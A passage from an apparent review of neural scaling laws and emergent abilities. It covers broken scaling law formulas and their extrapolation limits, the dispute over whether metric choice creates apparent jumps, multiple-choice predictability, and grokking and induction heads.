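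Wu and Lo compare the curve for easy questions to double descent because the error falls, rises and falls again. The evidence for a shared cause is weak. They did not measure training error, so they could not check whether the peak lies near the interpolation threshold. Their horizontal axis combines models from 19 families with different training data. They also did not test whether regularisation or more data would move or flatten the peak. Finally, they grouped the questions in three tasks without sudden jumps the same way. Most groups improved steadily and none showed the pattern, although a peak caused by the models' fit to their training data should have appeared there too.

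## A formula for broken scaling curves, and its limits

In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) proposed one formula for curves that a power law cannot fit, both those that turn back, as in double descent, and those that stay flat and then change abruptly, as in arithmetic. They also used it to work out how close measurements must get to an abrupt change before a forecaster can predict the rest of the curve.

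### Why earlier formulas cannot turn back

When b and c are positive, the basic power law, L = a + b·x^(−c), has a negative slope, −c·b·x^(−c−1), at every scale. It therefore cannot reproduce a double-descent curve, whose slope changes sign twice.

Jumps cause a different problem. A score that stays near zero, climbs and then levels off near 100% has an inflection point, where the curve stops getting steeper and starts to flatten. A power law on ordinary axes has no inflection point, because it is steepest at the smallest scale and flattens from there on.

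Caballero and colleagues checked four earlier formulas for these two properties.

| Formula | Can it turn back? | Can it have an inflection point? |
|---|---|---|
| y = b·x^(−c) | no | no |
| y = a + b·x^(−c) | no | no |
| y = a + b·(1/x + d)^c | no | no |
| (y − a)/(y₀ − y)^k = b·x^(−c) | no | yes |

In the last formula, y₀ is the error of random guessing, which lets the curve start flat. But the formula gives exactly one scale x for each error y. A double-descent curve can pass through the same error at three scales, so no choice of constants can reproduce it.

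### Breaks as extra factors

The broken scaling law multiplies the power law by one extra factor for each of n breaks:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ·fᵢ), for i = 1 to n

Here y is a measure of performance, such as test loss or error, and x is the scale. The symbol ∏ means that the factors for all the breaks are multiplied together. After subtracting a, the curve on logarithmic axes is a chain of nearly straight segments, and each constant controls one feature of it:

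- **a** is the value that y approaches as x grows without limit.
- **b** sets the height of the first segment.
- **c₀** sets its slope, which is −c₀.
- **dᵢ** is the scale at which break i occurs.
- **cᵢ** is the amount by which the curve steepens at break i. A negative value flattens the curve or turns it upwards.
- **fᵢ** sets how gradual break i is. Small values make it sharp.

When x is far below dᵢ, the term (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ) is close to zero, so the factor is close to 1. When x is far above dᵢ, the term is much larger than 1, and the factor is approximately (x/dᵢ)^(−cᵢ), which is another power law. Astronomers already used such formulas, for instance to describe the energies of cosmic rays.

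Two breaks are enough to produce double descent. One example has a = 0, b = 40%, c₀ = 0.3, c₁ = −0.6 and c₂ = 0.8, with sharp breaks at x = 10 and x = 100. The slope starts at −0.3, changes to +0.3 at the first break and changes to −0.5 at the second. The error therefore falls from about 40% at x = 1 to 20% at x = 10, rises to 40% at x = 100, and falls to 13% at x = 1,000. For a sudden jump in ability, c₀ is zero, which keeps the error flat while the model performs at chance, and a sharp break with a large c₁ follows.

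### Comparisons with the earlier formulas

Caballero and colleagues tested the formula against rival formulas on a public collection of scaling curves. They fitted each formula to the results at smaller scales and compared its predictions with the results at larger ones. The 72 vision curves relate the number of pretraining images to a model's error at classifying new kinds of image from a few examples. The 20 language curves cover translation, next-token prediction and BIG-bench tasks. The broken law gave the best predictions on 69% of the vision curves, compared with 14% for the runner-up. On the language curves, it was best on 75%, compared with 10% for the runner-up.

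These percentages do not measure how much better the predictions were. In a 2022 workshop version of *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, the average extrapolation error was only 14% lower than that of the best earlier method. Results varied widely between curves. On one curve for ImageNet, the broken law's predictions were typically off by 0.7%, compared with 3% for the best rival. On one for Caltech101, another image collection, they were off by about 24%, compared with 13% for a plain power law. Caballero and colleagues suspect that the fitted points in such cases ended near or before a break and were too few to tell a break from noise.

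*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) independently retested all five formulas on the same vision curves, with results less favourable to the broken law. Its average error, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.0406, compared with 0.0415 for the formula with an inflection point. On 192 curves that track language models as they train on more tokens, the broken law was the least accurate of the five, with an error of 0.100 compared with 0.041 for the best.

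The broken law had the lowest error of the five on 16 double-descent curves, at 0.047 compared with 0.091 for the next best. But the code that Lee and colleagues obtained from Caballero's team had no rule for choosing the number of breaks, so they wrote their own. Depending on the rule, the error on double descent ranged from 0.038 to 0.099. The choice of rule therefore mattered about as much as the choice of formula, and may explain some of the poor results elsewhere.

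### Double descent after the turns

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* forecasts two double-descent curves from "Deep Double Descent", both for Transformers trained to translate, but the forecasts start late in the curves. In the curve of test loss against model width, the points used for fitting already included both breaks, so the formula had to predict only how the second descent would continue, not that the loss would rise and then fall again. The fit to the other curve has a single break. Neither result shows that the formula can predict a turn from only the points before it.

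### The four-digit addition experiment

To study a sharp break, Caballero and colleagues trained a very small Transformer to add four-digit numbers. It had about 200,000 parameters and a single block (one round of the attention and processing steps that larger Transformers repeat many times). They varied the number of training examples from 144 to 1,008. For each number of examples, they trained the model more than 1,000 times, using a different random seed for each run, and averaged the results.

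The averaged curve followed one power law up to a break at about 415 examples and a steeper one after it. The formula predicted the rest of the curve accurately only when the fitted points extended to at least 720 examples, 1.7 times the size at the break. The largest training set had 1,008 examples, so the accurate forecast covered at most a 1.4-fold increase in data.

To test whether random variation between runs was the obstacle, Caballero and colleagues generated artificial points directly from the fitted formula, as if they had averaged infinitely many runs. Extrapolation then worked when the points went up to 415 examples, but not when they stopped short of that. Repeating the small experiments without limit would therefore have let them stop at the break instead of well beyond it, but no earlier.

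### Why a sharp break is invisible in advance

The formula explains this result. The table shows how much a break at d = 415 with c₁ = 1 lowers the curve, as a percentage of the curve's height above a, when the break is sharp (f = 0.05) or gradual (f = 1). These values of c₁ and f are invented.

| Training examples | Sharp break (%) | Gradual break (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.000002 | 33 |
| 300 | 0.008 | 42 |
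| 350 | 0.16 | 46 |
| 415 | 3.4 | 50 |
| 720 | 42 | 63 |
| 830 | 50 | 67 |

The sharp break lowers the curve by about 2 parts in 100 million at 200 examples and by half at 830. Its effect is so small at 200 examples because the formula raises x/d to the power 1/f, which is 20 here. At that point x/d is 0.48, and 0.48 to the 20th power is less than one millionth. The gradual break has an exponent of 1 and has already lowered the curve by a third at 200 examples, so a forecaster can measure its effect.

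If single runs scatter by 10% around their average, averaging 1,000 of them reduces the uncertainty to about 0.3%. The sharp break would still be undetectable until roughly 360 examples, and detecting it at 200 examples would take about 19 trillion runs.

Even perfect averages would not help much, because curves with different breaks can be nearly identical well before the break. There, the break's factor is approximately 1 − c₁·f·(x/d)^(1/f). Doubling c₁ to 2 and moving the break from 415 to 430 leaves this expression unchanged. At 200 examples, the original and altered curves differ by about 3 parts in a million billion, close to the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic. At 830, the original has fallen by 50% and the altered curve by 73%. This is probably why the fit to noiseless points below the break also failed.

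### Three limits on prediction

Caballero and colleagues drew three conclusions:

- If a curve has a sharp enough break, accurate extrapolation requires measurements up to some minimum scale, however many runs the forecaster averages.
- If another sharp break lies far enough beyond the largest measured scale, no existing method can extrapolate past it.
- If a sharp break lies far enough below the largest measured scale, points from before it are often useless for predicting what comes next.

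The figures of 720 and 415 are specific to one formula, one task, one tiny model and one fitting program. In principle, error-free values along any stretch of the curve would determine all the constants, so the minimum of 415 in the simulation results from rounding and the fitting method. More precise arithmetic might lower it, but real measurements would never be accurate enough to benefit.

Early points are useless partly because the formula lets the slope after a break take any value, whatever the slope before it. A theory that connected the two slopes would make early points informative. Caballero and colleagues also found cases in which early points helped, because only one fitted point lay beyond the break and one point cannot determine a slope.

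If two possible curves agree to within measurement error at every measured point and separate later, no method can determine from those points alone which is right. For example, a forecaster who stops measuring at 200 examples cannot distinguish the curve with a sharp break at 415 from the same curve with no break. The forecaster needs other information to choose between them, such as knowledge of how similar curves have behaved or a different measurement on the same models.

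Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the formula to several kinds of scale at once, such as model size and training steps. They tested it on a task where a network sees 40 binary digits and must learn whether the number of ones among four particular digits is odd. Test loss does not visibly improve for the first few hundred training steps, yet the extended formula extrapolated the curves accurately. It could do so only when some of the fitted points lay close enough to each break, the same condition as in 2022.

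### Flexibility and the number of points

With enough breaks, the formula can fit any smooth curve, as Caballero and colleagues acknowledged in 2022. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* includes a proof for a more general case. On logarithmic axes, the formula has the same form as a neural network with one hidden layer, which can approximate any continuous curve over a limited range if it has enough units. A close fit to existing measurements is therefore no evidence that the formula is right. The formula has to be tested by how well it predicts points left out of the fit, and how few breaks it needs to do so. Caballero and colleagues report that the number of breaks needed is often quite small.

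*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* uses the word "break" broadly. It counts any curve with at least one break as showing "emergent" behaviour, and that includes every curve it plots, many of which bend only gently. Successful extrapolations of these curves are therefore weak evidence that the formula can predict jumps as sharp as the one in addition.

Fitting the formula also requires many data points. It has three constants plus three more for each break, so a curve with one break has six constants and a curve with two has nine. Holding out the largest of GPT-3's eight sizes leaves seven points, barely enough for one break and too few for two. Caballero and colleagues predicted some of the largest model's scores from those seven, but they warn that many other tasks would need far more points, because results vary more between seeds when the horizontal axis is the number of parameters. They also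 note that companies with more compute can produce more points and may make better forecasts than universities.

Later studies have found breaks in other settings. In *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science*, Großmann, Grunert and Runge (2026) trained networks on 2,500 to 160,000 metallic compounds to predict how each one interacts with light. The break came at roughly 27,000 to 52,000 compounds, depending on the network. Doubling the data reduced the loss by 10 to 12% before the break and by 23 to 25% after it. A forecaster with only the smaller datasets would have underestimated the value of collecting more data. Großmann and colleagues chose the broken law by a criterion that penalises extra constants, so its flexibility alone does not explain the result. But whether a break appears can depend on the size of the model, as networks with about a million parameters followed a simple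 power law.

The opposite kind of break appears during the training of language models. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) fitted the formula with one break to models of 14 million to 7 billion parameters. Test loss fell quickly at first, but the decline slowed abruptly after 3,700 to 6,000 training steps. Forecasts that extended the early slope would have been far too optimistic. Like the materials study, this one used the formula to describe breaks that had already occurred.

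When a curve bends gradually, a simpler formula may extrapolate better. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) uses the sum of two power laws and a constant. If both power laws fall with compute, their sum can bend only from a steeper slope to a shallower one on logarithmic axes, so it can represent a slowdown but not a jump or a change of direction.

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) compares four formulas on models that predict how a scene will change when a robot moves. It fits the formulas to models with 22 million to 2 billion parameters, then uses them to predict the error of models with 4 and 8 billion. In the table, "steadily changing slope" means a power law whose exponent changes in proportion to the logarithm of compute.

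| Formula | Extrapolation error, real robot (× 10⁻³) | Extrapolation error, simulation (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Steadily changing slope | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Broken law with one break | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extended broken law (2026) | 1.4 | 5.7 |

The broken law beat the power law on both tests, but the formula with a steadily changing slope beat them both, with four constants instead of the broken law's six. The extended version did worse than the original. The comparison covers one family of models whose curves bend smoothly, so it does not show which formula would do best near a sharp break.

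### Forecasting a range of possible curves

Each of these formulas produces a single curve, which doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is, even when a break lies ahead. Lee and colleagues instead use a Bayesian method to give a probability for each possible outcome. The method starts with assumptions about which curves are likely and updates them using the measured points.

One forecasting method uses a Transformer trained on 1.6 million artificial scaling curves. A program generates three types of curve: a smooth fall, a fall with one to three breaks, and a fall followed by a rise and another fall. In training, the Transformer received the first part of each curve and learned to assign probabilities to the values that followed. Given the first part of a real curve, it produces a median forecast and a range around it, without fitting a formula.

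Lee and colleagues' method had an average error of 0.034 on the 16 double-descent curves, compared with 0.047 for the broken law. It did best when the measured points ended on the rising part of the curve. A broken law fitted to such points predicts that the error will rise forever, because nothing in the points indicates another break. The Transformer had learned from the artificial curves that a rise ends in a fall, so it predicted a fall at some uncertain later scale. That assumption suits double descent, but it would mislead a forecaster on tasks where performance keeps getting worse, as PaLM's did on four of the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks.

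The forecast range does not reliably widen before an unseen break because Lee and colleagues deliberately trained the Transformer without certain breaks. When the measured section of a curve used for training ended in a fall, they allowed no further break after it. They reasoned that almost anything could happen after an unseen break, so preparing the model for one would make the ranges too wide and the predictions poor. The Transformer therefore learned to predict that a falling curve would keep falling. The only failure among the examples they discuss is a curve whose measured points end during the first descent, before the error rises. They consider that case inherently unpredictable from the points alone.

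The stated probabilities were also inaccurate, though less so than those of rival methods. Lee and colleagues compared the stated confidence with how often the true value fell within the range, and averaged the squared differences. On double descent the average was 0.083, equivalent to a typical gap of about 29 percentage points, compared with 0.207 for a Bayesian version of the broken law. These scores may overstate the method's accuracy, because Lee and colleagues had adjusted the artificial curves by hand to resemble real ones from various fields.

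Allowing for turns makes predictions worse on curves that have none. Adding curves with a rising section to the training set reduced the error on double descent from 0.051 to 0.033, but increased it on language curves from 0.015 to 0.019. Lee and colleagues attribute the increase to the simplicity of the language curves, saying that considering possible turns only made them harder to predict.

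## Whether the jumps come from the scoring

A broken scaling law represents a jump as a change of slope in the performance curve itself. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that a task score can jump without such a break, because the scoring rule can make steady improvement look abrupt. They disputed the claim that language models' outputs change sharply and unpredictably with scale, but did not dispute that larger models have abilities that smaller ones lack.

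### How a steady gain becomes a jump

Exact match counts an answer as correct only if every token is correct. If each token is correct with probability p, independently of the others, a five-token answer is correct with probability p⁵. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 0.9, exact match rises from 0.03 to 0.17 and then to 0.59. Both steps raise p by 0.2, but the second adds about three times as much to the score.

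Schaeffer and colleagues combined this with a scaling law in which the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters. The probability p of a right token is e^(−loss), so the probability of an exact match on a k-token answer is e^(−k·loss). The expected number of wrong tokens is k·(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises. The table uses five-token answers and invented losses that halve with each tenfold increase in parameters.

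| Parameters | Loss per token | p | Exact match (%) | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.40 | 0.09 | 0.0006 | 4.5 |
| 1 billion | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| 10 billion | 0.60 | 0.55 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| 100 billion | 0.30 | 0.74 | 22 | 1.3 |
| 1 trillion | 0.15 | 0.86 | 47 | 0.7 |

Exact match is close to zero for the two smallest models and then climbs, although the loss follows a single power law across all model sizes. The number of wrong tokens falls at a fairly even rate from the smallest model up.

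Multiple-choice tests have a different kind of threshold. They usually give full credit if the model assigns the right option a higher probability than any other, and no credit otherwise. A model can therefore improve on a question for a long time without getting credit, then get full credit once the right option's probability slightly exceeds the others. The Brier score changes gradually as the probabilities change. It is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest, so lower scores are better.

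### Small success rates that read as zero

The measured success rate on a test with n questions cannot fall between 0 and 1/n. Schaeffer and colleagues compare this to estimating how often a coin lands heads from a single flip, which can only give 0 or 1.

The billion-parameter model in the table gets 0.25% of answers right. It has a 78% chance of getting none right on a test of 100 questions, but a chance of under 1% on a test of 2,000. The number of questions needed for a 95% chance of at least one right answer is roughly 3 divided by the success rate, which is 1,200 for this model and about 490,000 for the smallest one. A score of zero on a short test therefore does not show that a model lacks an ability entirely.

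This problem affected some of the original GPT-3 results more than others. The six smallest models got enough of the 2,000 three-digit sums right to show a slow improvement. On four-digit sums, they got between 0 and 3 right, too few to reveal a trend.

### Tests on language and vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. Exact-match accuracy jumped with model size when the right answer had four or five digits. The researchers then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to reach the right answer. Performance on this measure improved smoothly.

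They also generated more test problems and found that every model did better than chance, even on exact match. Accuracy fell by a roughly constant factor with each extra digit in the answer, as the formula predicts.

Four models are not many for judging whether improvement is smooth, especially with a 26-fold gap between the largest two. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* also objects that the results from the enlarged test are plotted on a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gentle.

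The original GPT-3 scores suggest that exact match explains only part of the jump in three-digit addition. If each answer has three digits and the model gets each one right or wrong independently, the cube root of the score is the success rate per digit. That rate is 0.11 at 125 million parameters, 0.21 at 6.7 billion, 0.44 at 13 billion and 0.93 at 175 billion. It slightly less than doubled while the model grew 54-fold, then more than doubled when the model's size roughly doubled again. The calculation is rough, because errors in different digits are related and GPT-3's tokens do not correspond to single digits. Still, taking the cube root should remove the sharpening that exact match causes, and the success rate per digit still rises faster after 6.7 billion parameters.

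For the second test, Schaeffer and colleagues surveyed BIG-bench, whose tasks use 39 preferred scoring rules between them. They calculated the breakthroughness of the published results and found possible jumps under at most 5 of the 39 rules. They then examined a list of jumps compiled by hand by Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper on emergent abilities. More than 92% of these jumps occurred under exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used those two rules.

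The cut-off for breakthroughness also affects what counts as a jump. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Schaeffer and colleagues required a value above 100. Four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have a value of only 8.5, though many people would call the step from 20% to 90% a jump.

Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest that some reported jumps may be due to chance. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, which can be paired with about 40 scoring rules and about 10 model families, so there are some 88,000 combinations in which a jump could appear by chance.

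For a more direct check, Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had shown jumps in multiple-choice accuracy and rescored them with the Brier score. The jumps disappeared. Du, Zeng and colleagues reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that the Brier score can improve when a model has learned nothing about the questions. On a four-option test with right answers spread evenly across the options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Both are guessing, so only a score below 0.75 indicates any ability. Du and colleagues estimate that only the largest model beat the equivalent of this chance level on the four LaMDA tasks, but their estimate relies on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues had scaled the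 scores.

In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues produced jumps on purpose in vision networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of sudden abilities. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs from CIFAR-100. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they scored the networks by how many photographs had an error below a fixed cut-off, the score stayed low and then rose sharply. Transformers also improved steadily at classifying single handwritten characters, but appeared to gain the ability suddenly when they had to classify several in a row correctly to get any credit.

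The vision experiments show that a scoring rule alone can create a jump, but they cannot establish that scoring caused any particular jump in a language model.

### When only the whole answer counts

Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023) that people often care about exact match. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. Token edit distance is one such rule. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* points out that a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 has only one token wrong but has missed the sum by 7,000.

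The computer scientist Boaz Barak made a related argument in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory. An athlete's jump height may grow steadily with training, but the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply as that height approaches one metre. Barak accepts that a smoother measure removes many abrupt curves, but he does not conclude that all emergent abilities are a mirage. A long chain of reasoning succeeds only if every step does, so the sharp rise comes from the task as well as the scoring. For many real tasks, nobody knows how to break the problem into simpler, predictable parts before a model has solved it. A developer might therefore predict a larger model's loss precisely without knowing which new tasks it will be able to do.

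*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested the step-by-step argument on newer models. If every step succeeds with the same probability p, a model has an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without a mistake. That is about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and about 138 at p = 0.995. Raising p by half a percentage point, which would be hard to detect on a test of single steps, doubles the length of task the model can complete.

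To measure this, they gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. In each turn, the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. Nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models they tested, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to make an error within 15 turns when it answered without intermediate reasoning.

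The accuracy of each step fell as the conversation grew longer, whereas the simple formula treats it as constant. It fell even when Sinha and colleagues replaced all the earlier answers with correct ones, and it fell further when they inserted wrong answers. The wrong answers also made larger models less accurate, but not models that reason before answering. These reasoning models could also complete far longer tasks. GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best.

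### Smooth scores found in hindsight

Finding a smooth score after a jump is much easier than using one to predict the jump. An analyst who has seen the results can turn any steadily rising curve into a straight line by rescaling the vertical axis. A forecaster has to choose the score in advance, extrapolate it, and convert the prediction into the score that matters.

The formula gives an approximate conversion for exact match, but other scores may have none. In *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, a 2024 Quanta Magazine article on the dispute, the computer scientist Tianshi Li objected that Schaeffer and colleagues had not explained how to predict which scores would rise abruptly, or when. In that sense, Li said, the abilities were still unpredictable. Wei had acknowledged in 2023 that a smooth score would be very valuable if it could predict an abrupt one, but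 knew of no substantial evidence that any could. Wei also rejected the objection that training models at more sizes would make the curves look smooth, because extending the flat part of a curve would still not predict the rise.

There is now better evidence that continuous scores are informative even before models can do a task. *Signal and Noise* (2025) compares ordinary task scores with the negative log-probability of the right answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. The second measure distinguished models much more reliably on tasks that small models could not do at all. Most of these tasks required writing an answer rather than choosing one.

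*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) scores models on how well they predict solutions written by an expert. A small model that can't solve a problem may still be fairly good at predicting the next token of someone else's solution. The best score checked whether the expert's token was among the model's five likeliest, with weights based on token frequency. With about one hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute, it ranked training datasets correctly more than 85% of the time. Doing as well with ordinary task scores took roughly 10,000 times more compute.

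These rankings help a developer choose between datasets, which is easier than predicting the model size at which a score will rise suddenly. To predict that size, forecasters have tried using thresholds in pretraining loss and very finely measured success rates.

### Jumps that remain under continuous scores

Some jumps remain under a continuous score, so scoring does not cause every jump. Wei gives the example of a BIG-bench task that involves writing words in the International Phonetic Alphabet, where the loss has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend. On some other tasks, scores that give partial credit rise at the same scale as exact match.

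Not all of these examples are convincing. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* cites a jump in French-to-English translation under BLEU, which compares short sequences of words in a translation with those in a reference version. BLEU gives partial credit, but Schaeffer and colleagues had shown that it is still a sharp measure. A translation with no matching four-word sequence can score zero even if all its shorter sequences match.

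Du and colleagues have stronger evidence. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training on MMLU and C-Eval, a set of exam questions in Chinese. The models did no better than guessing on accuracy, the probability of the right answer or the Brier score until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2. Performance then climbed gradually. The results support the claim that an ability can be absent below a threshold more than the claim that it arrives all at once.

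When Wu and Lo used their own continuous score, the rise on the Persian questions became smooth, but the rises on MMLU and arithmetic stayed sharp.

Differences between training runs can also produce a jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* describes experiments in which 200 small Transformers at each size learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seeds. At many sizes, the runs split into one group that did well and another that did badly. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose mostly gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A developer who trains one model at each size will probably get the most common result each time, and so will see a jump.

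To check whether exact match had caused the split, the researchers replaced it with the highest loss on any token of the right answer, which changes continuously. The two groups remained. Two groups also appeared when the researchers reset the final layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, some runs scored near 0% and the rest scored 25% or more. The split was statistically significant in the loss as well. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored around 25% or better in every run.

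The split in MMLU scores reflected answer format more than knowledge. Runs near 0% scored worse than guessing because they had not learned to answer with one of the permitted options. Nobody has repeated this experiment by training large language models from scratch dozens of times, because it would cost too much.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes two other recent studies that support different conclusions. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and measured how well models learned the facts. Learning changed abruptly with both model size and the share of biographies, and the changes were visible in the loss on held-out data. Sun and Wang (2025) analysed results from 1,186 models on six benchmarks and from 4,569 models on six harder ones. They found no sharp jump on any of the twelve, although some curves rose and fell in waves.

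The second study covers far more models than the original reports of emergence, but pooling results from different model families could hide jumps. If one family improves suddenly at 7 billion parameters and another at 30 billion, their combined curve will rise more gradually than either family's own curve.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

The 2023 paper recommended continuous scores for forecasting. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that a continuous score is not always enough. They studied five families of language models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and traced the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into accuracy.

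The calculation starts with the log-probability of the right answer among everything the model could have written. Taking the exponential gives the probability, and dividing this by the total probability of the available options gives the right answer's share. Accuracy is 1 if that share is the largest and 0 otherwise. The Brier score also uses these shares.

For each question, the researchers measured how closely the score at each stage followed training compute across the models in a family. A correlation of 1 means that more compute always brought a better score. These are the results for ARC Challenge, a set of science questions:

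| Score | Questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of the right answer | about 90% |
| Probability of the right answer | about 90% |
| Its share among the available options | about 40% |
| Brier score | about 40% |
| Accuracy | fewer still |

Taking the exponential changes nothing here, because it keeps the models in the same order. The largest loss comes at the next stage, when the probabilities of the wrong options enter the calculation. The pattern was similar on the other benchmarks.

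Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.02 and each of three wrong options 0.01. The right answer has 40% of the total probability given to the four options, and the model scores 1. A larger model gives the right answer 0.10 and the wrong options 0.15, 0.03 and 0.02. It is five times as likely as the small model to produce the right answer, but that answer's share has fallen to 33%, and the model scores 0 because one wrong option is more likely. To predict accuracy on this question, a forecaster would also have to predict the probability of the most likely wrong option.

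Schaeffer and colleagues explain that such fluctuations do not cancel out over many questions, because a shift in probability between two wrong options matters only if one of them is close to overtaking the right answer. The average probability of wrong options across a benchmark is a poor guide to which questions are close. As compute increases, the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, so it might be possible to fit a separate trend to every option of every question. But for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and the researchers left open whether such trends would extrapolate.

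Du and colleagues used the same fact to defend emergence. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* found that the perplexity of right answers fell smoothly on almost all BIG-bench tasks. Du and colleagues objected that the perplexity of wrong answers fell too. A model that gives every plausible answer a higher probability has become better at writing plausible answers, but may be no better at choosing between them. *DataDecide* (2025), a study of how to choose training data with small models, therefore includes a score equal to the probability of the right option minus that of the most likely wrong one.

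### What is settled and what depends on the word

Both sides accept that exact-match scoring and short tests can make steady progress look sudden. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their paper did not rule out emergent abilities in language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. Finding out how many it explains would require retesting the individual cases with continuous scores and several seeds.

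Such a test would not settle the whole disagreement, because part of it is about what "emergent" means. A sudden rise in complete successes matters to someone who wants to know when a model becomes useful or dangerous, even if the success rate per token rose steadily. But if the question is whether the model itself changed suddenly, the steady rise per token is evidence that it did not.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that neither kind of curve can settle the question, and *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* adopts their argument. They say that in physics and biology, emergence means that a system has reorganised so that a simpler description can explain its behaviour. Showing this in a language model would require finding a mechanism inside the network that explains the ability without reference to every parameter. Researchers have found abrupt internal changes and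 candidate mechanisms for a few abilities, but have not tested most of the 137 on Wei's list in this way.

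## What changes inside a network when an ability appears

Researchers have to look inside the network to meet the standard that Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell set. Most who have done so compare checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at intervals during training, so they see jumps over training time. GPT-3's arithmetic scores jumped as model size increased, between separate models that had each finished training.

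A sudden jump in ability during training can produce a jump across model sizes. Suppose larger models acquire an ability at an earlier training step, and every model trains for the same number of steps. The small models will then finish training before they acquire it, so the final scores will jump with size.

### Grokking

In *Grokking* (2022), Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small Transformers on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 97, for example, 60 + 50 gives 13, the remainder after dividing 110 by 97. In one experiment, they trained a network on half of all possible modular division equations. It got almost all of these right within 1,000 training steps but needed nearly a million to do as well on the other half. The researchers called this delayed improvement grokking.

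Nanda and colleagues worked out what happens during the delay in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Their one-layer Transformer learned to add with a modulus of 113 by treating each number as an angle. A full turn brings a point on a circle back to its start, so adding angles wraps around automatically, as modular addition requires. With a modulus of 12, for example, 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150 degrees. Their sum, 420 degrees, points the same way as 60 degrees, which stands for 2.

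The network memorised the training equations first. It then gradually developed the rotation method, but accuracy on new equations stayed low because the memorised answers still interfered. Accuracy rose sharply only as weight decay removed the memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues detected the gradual progress by keeping only the rotation method's contribution to the output and measuring the loss. This loss began to improve well before accuracy on new equations did.

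This may not explain much about large models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* points out that grokking typically occurs on small algorithmic datasets and weakens as the dataset grows. Attempts to observe it in realistic settings have failed so far. Researchers have produced it with other kinds of data, but only by starting the network with unusually large weights. The effect is also less striking in the loss than in accuracy.

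*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes grokking from abrupt learning, in which the training loss itself drops suddenly. Language models are trained on most of their text only once, so abrupt learning is the more likely source of jumps in their abilities.

### Induction heads

A Transformer moves information between positions in a text through components called attention heads. For each token, a head assigns a weight to that token and the ones before it, and copies information from each in proportion to its weight. These weights add up to 1 for each token and make up the head's attention pattern.

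*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) describes induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If "tion" followed "atten" earlier in a text, an induction head makes "tion" more likely as the next token when "atten" appears again.

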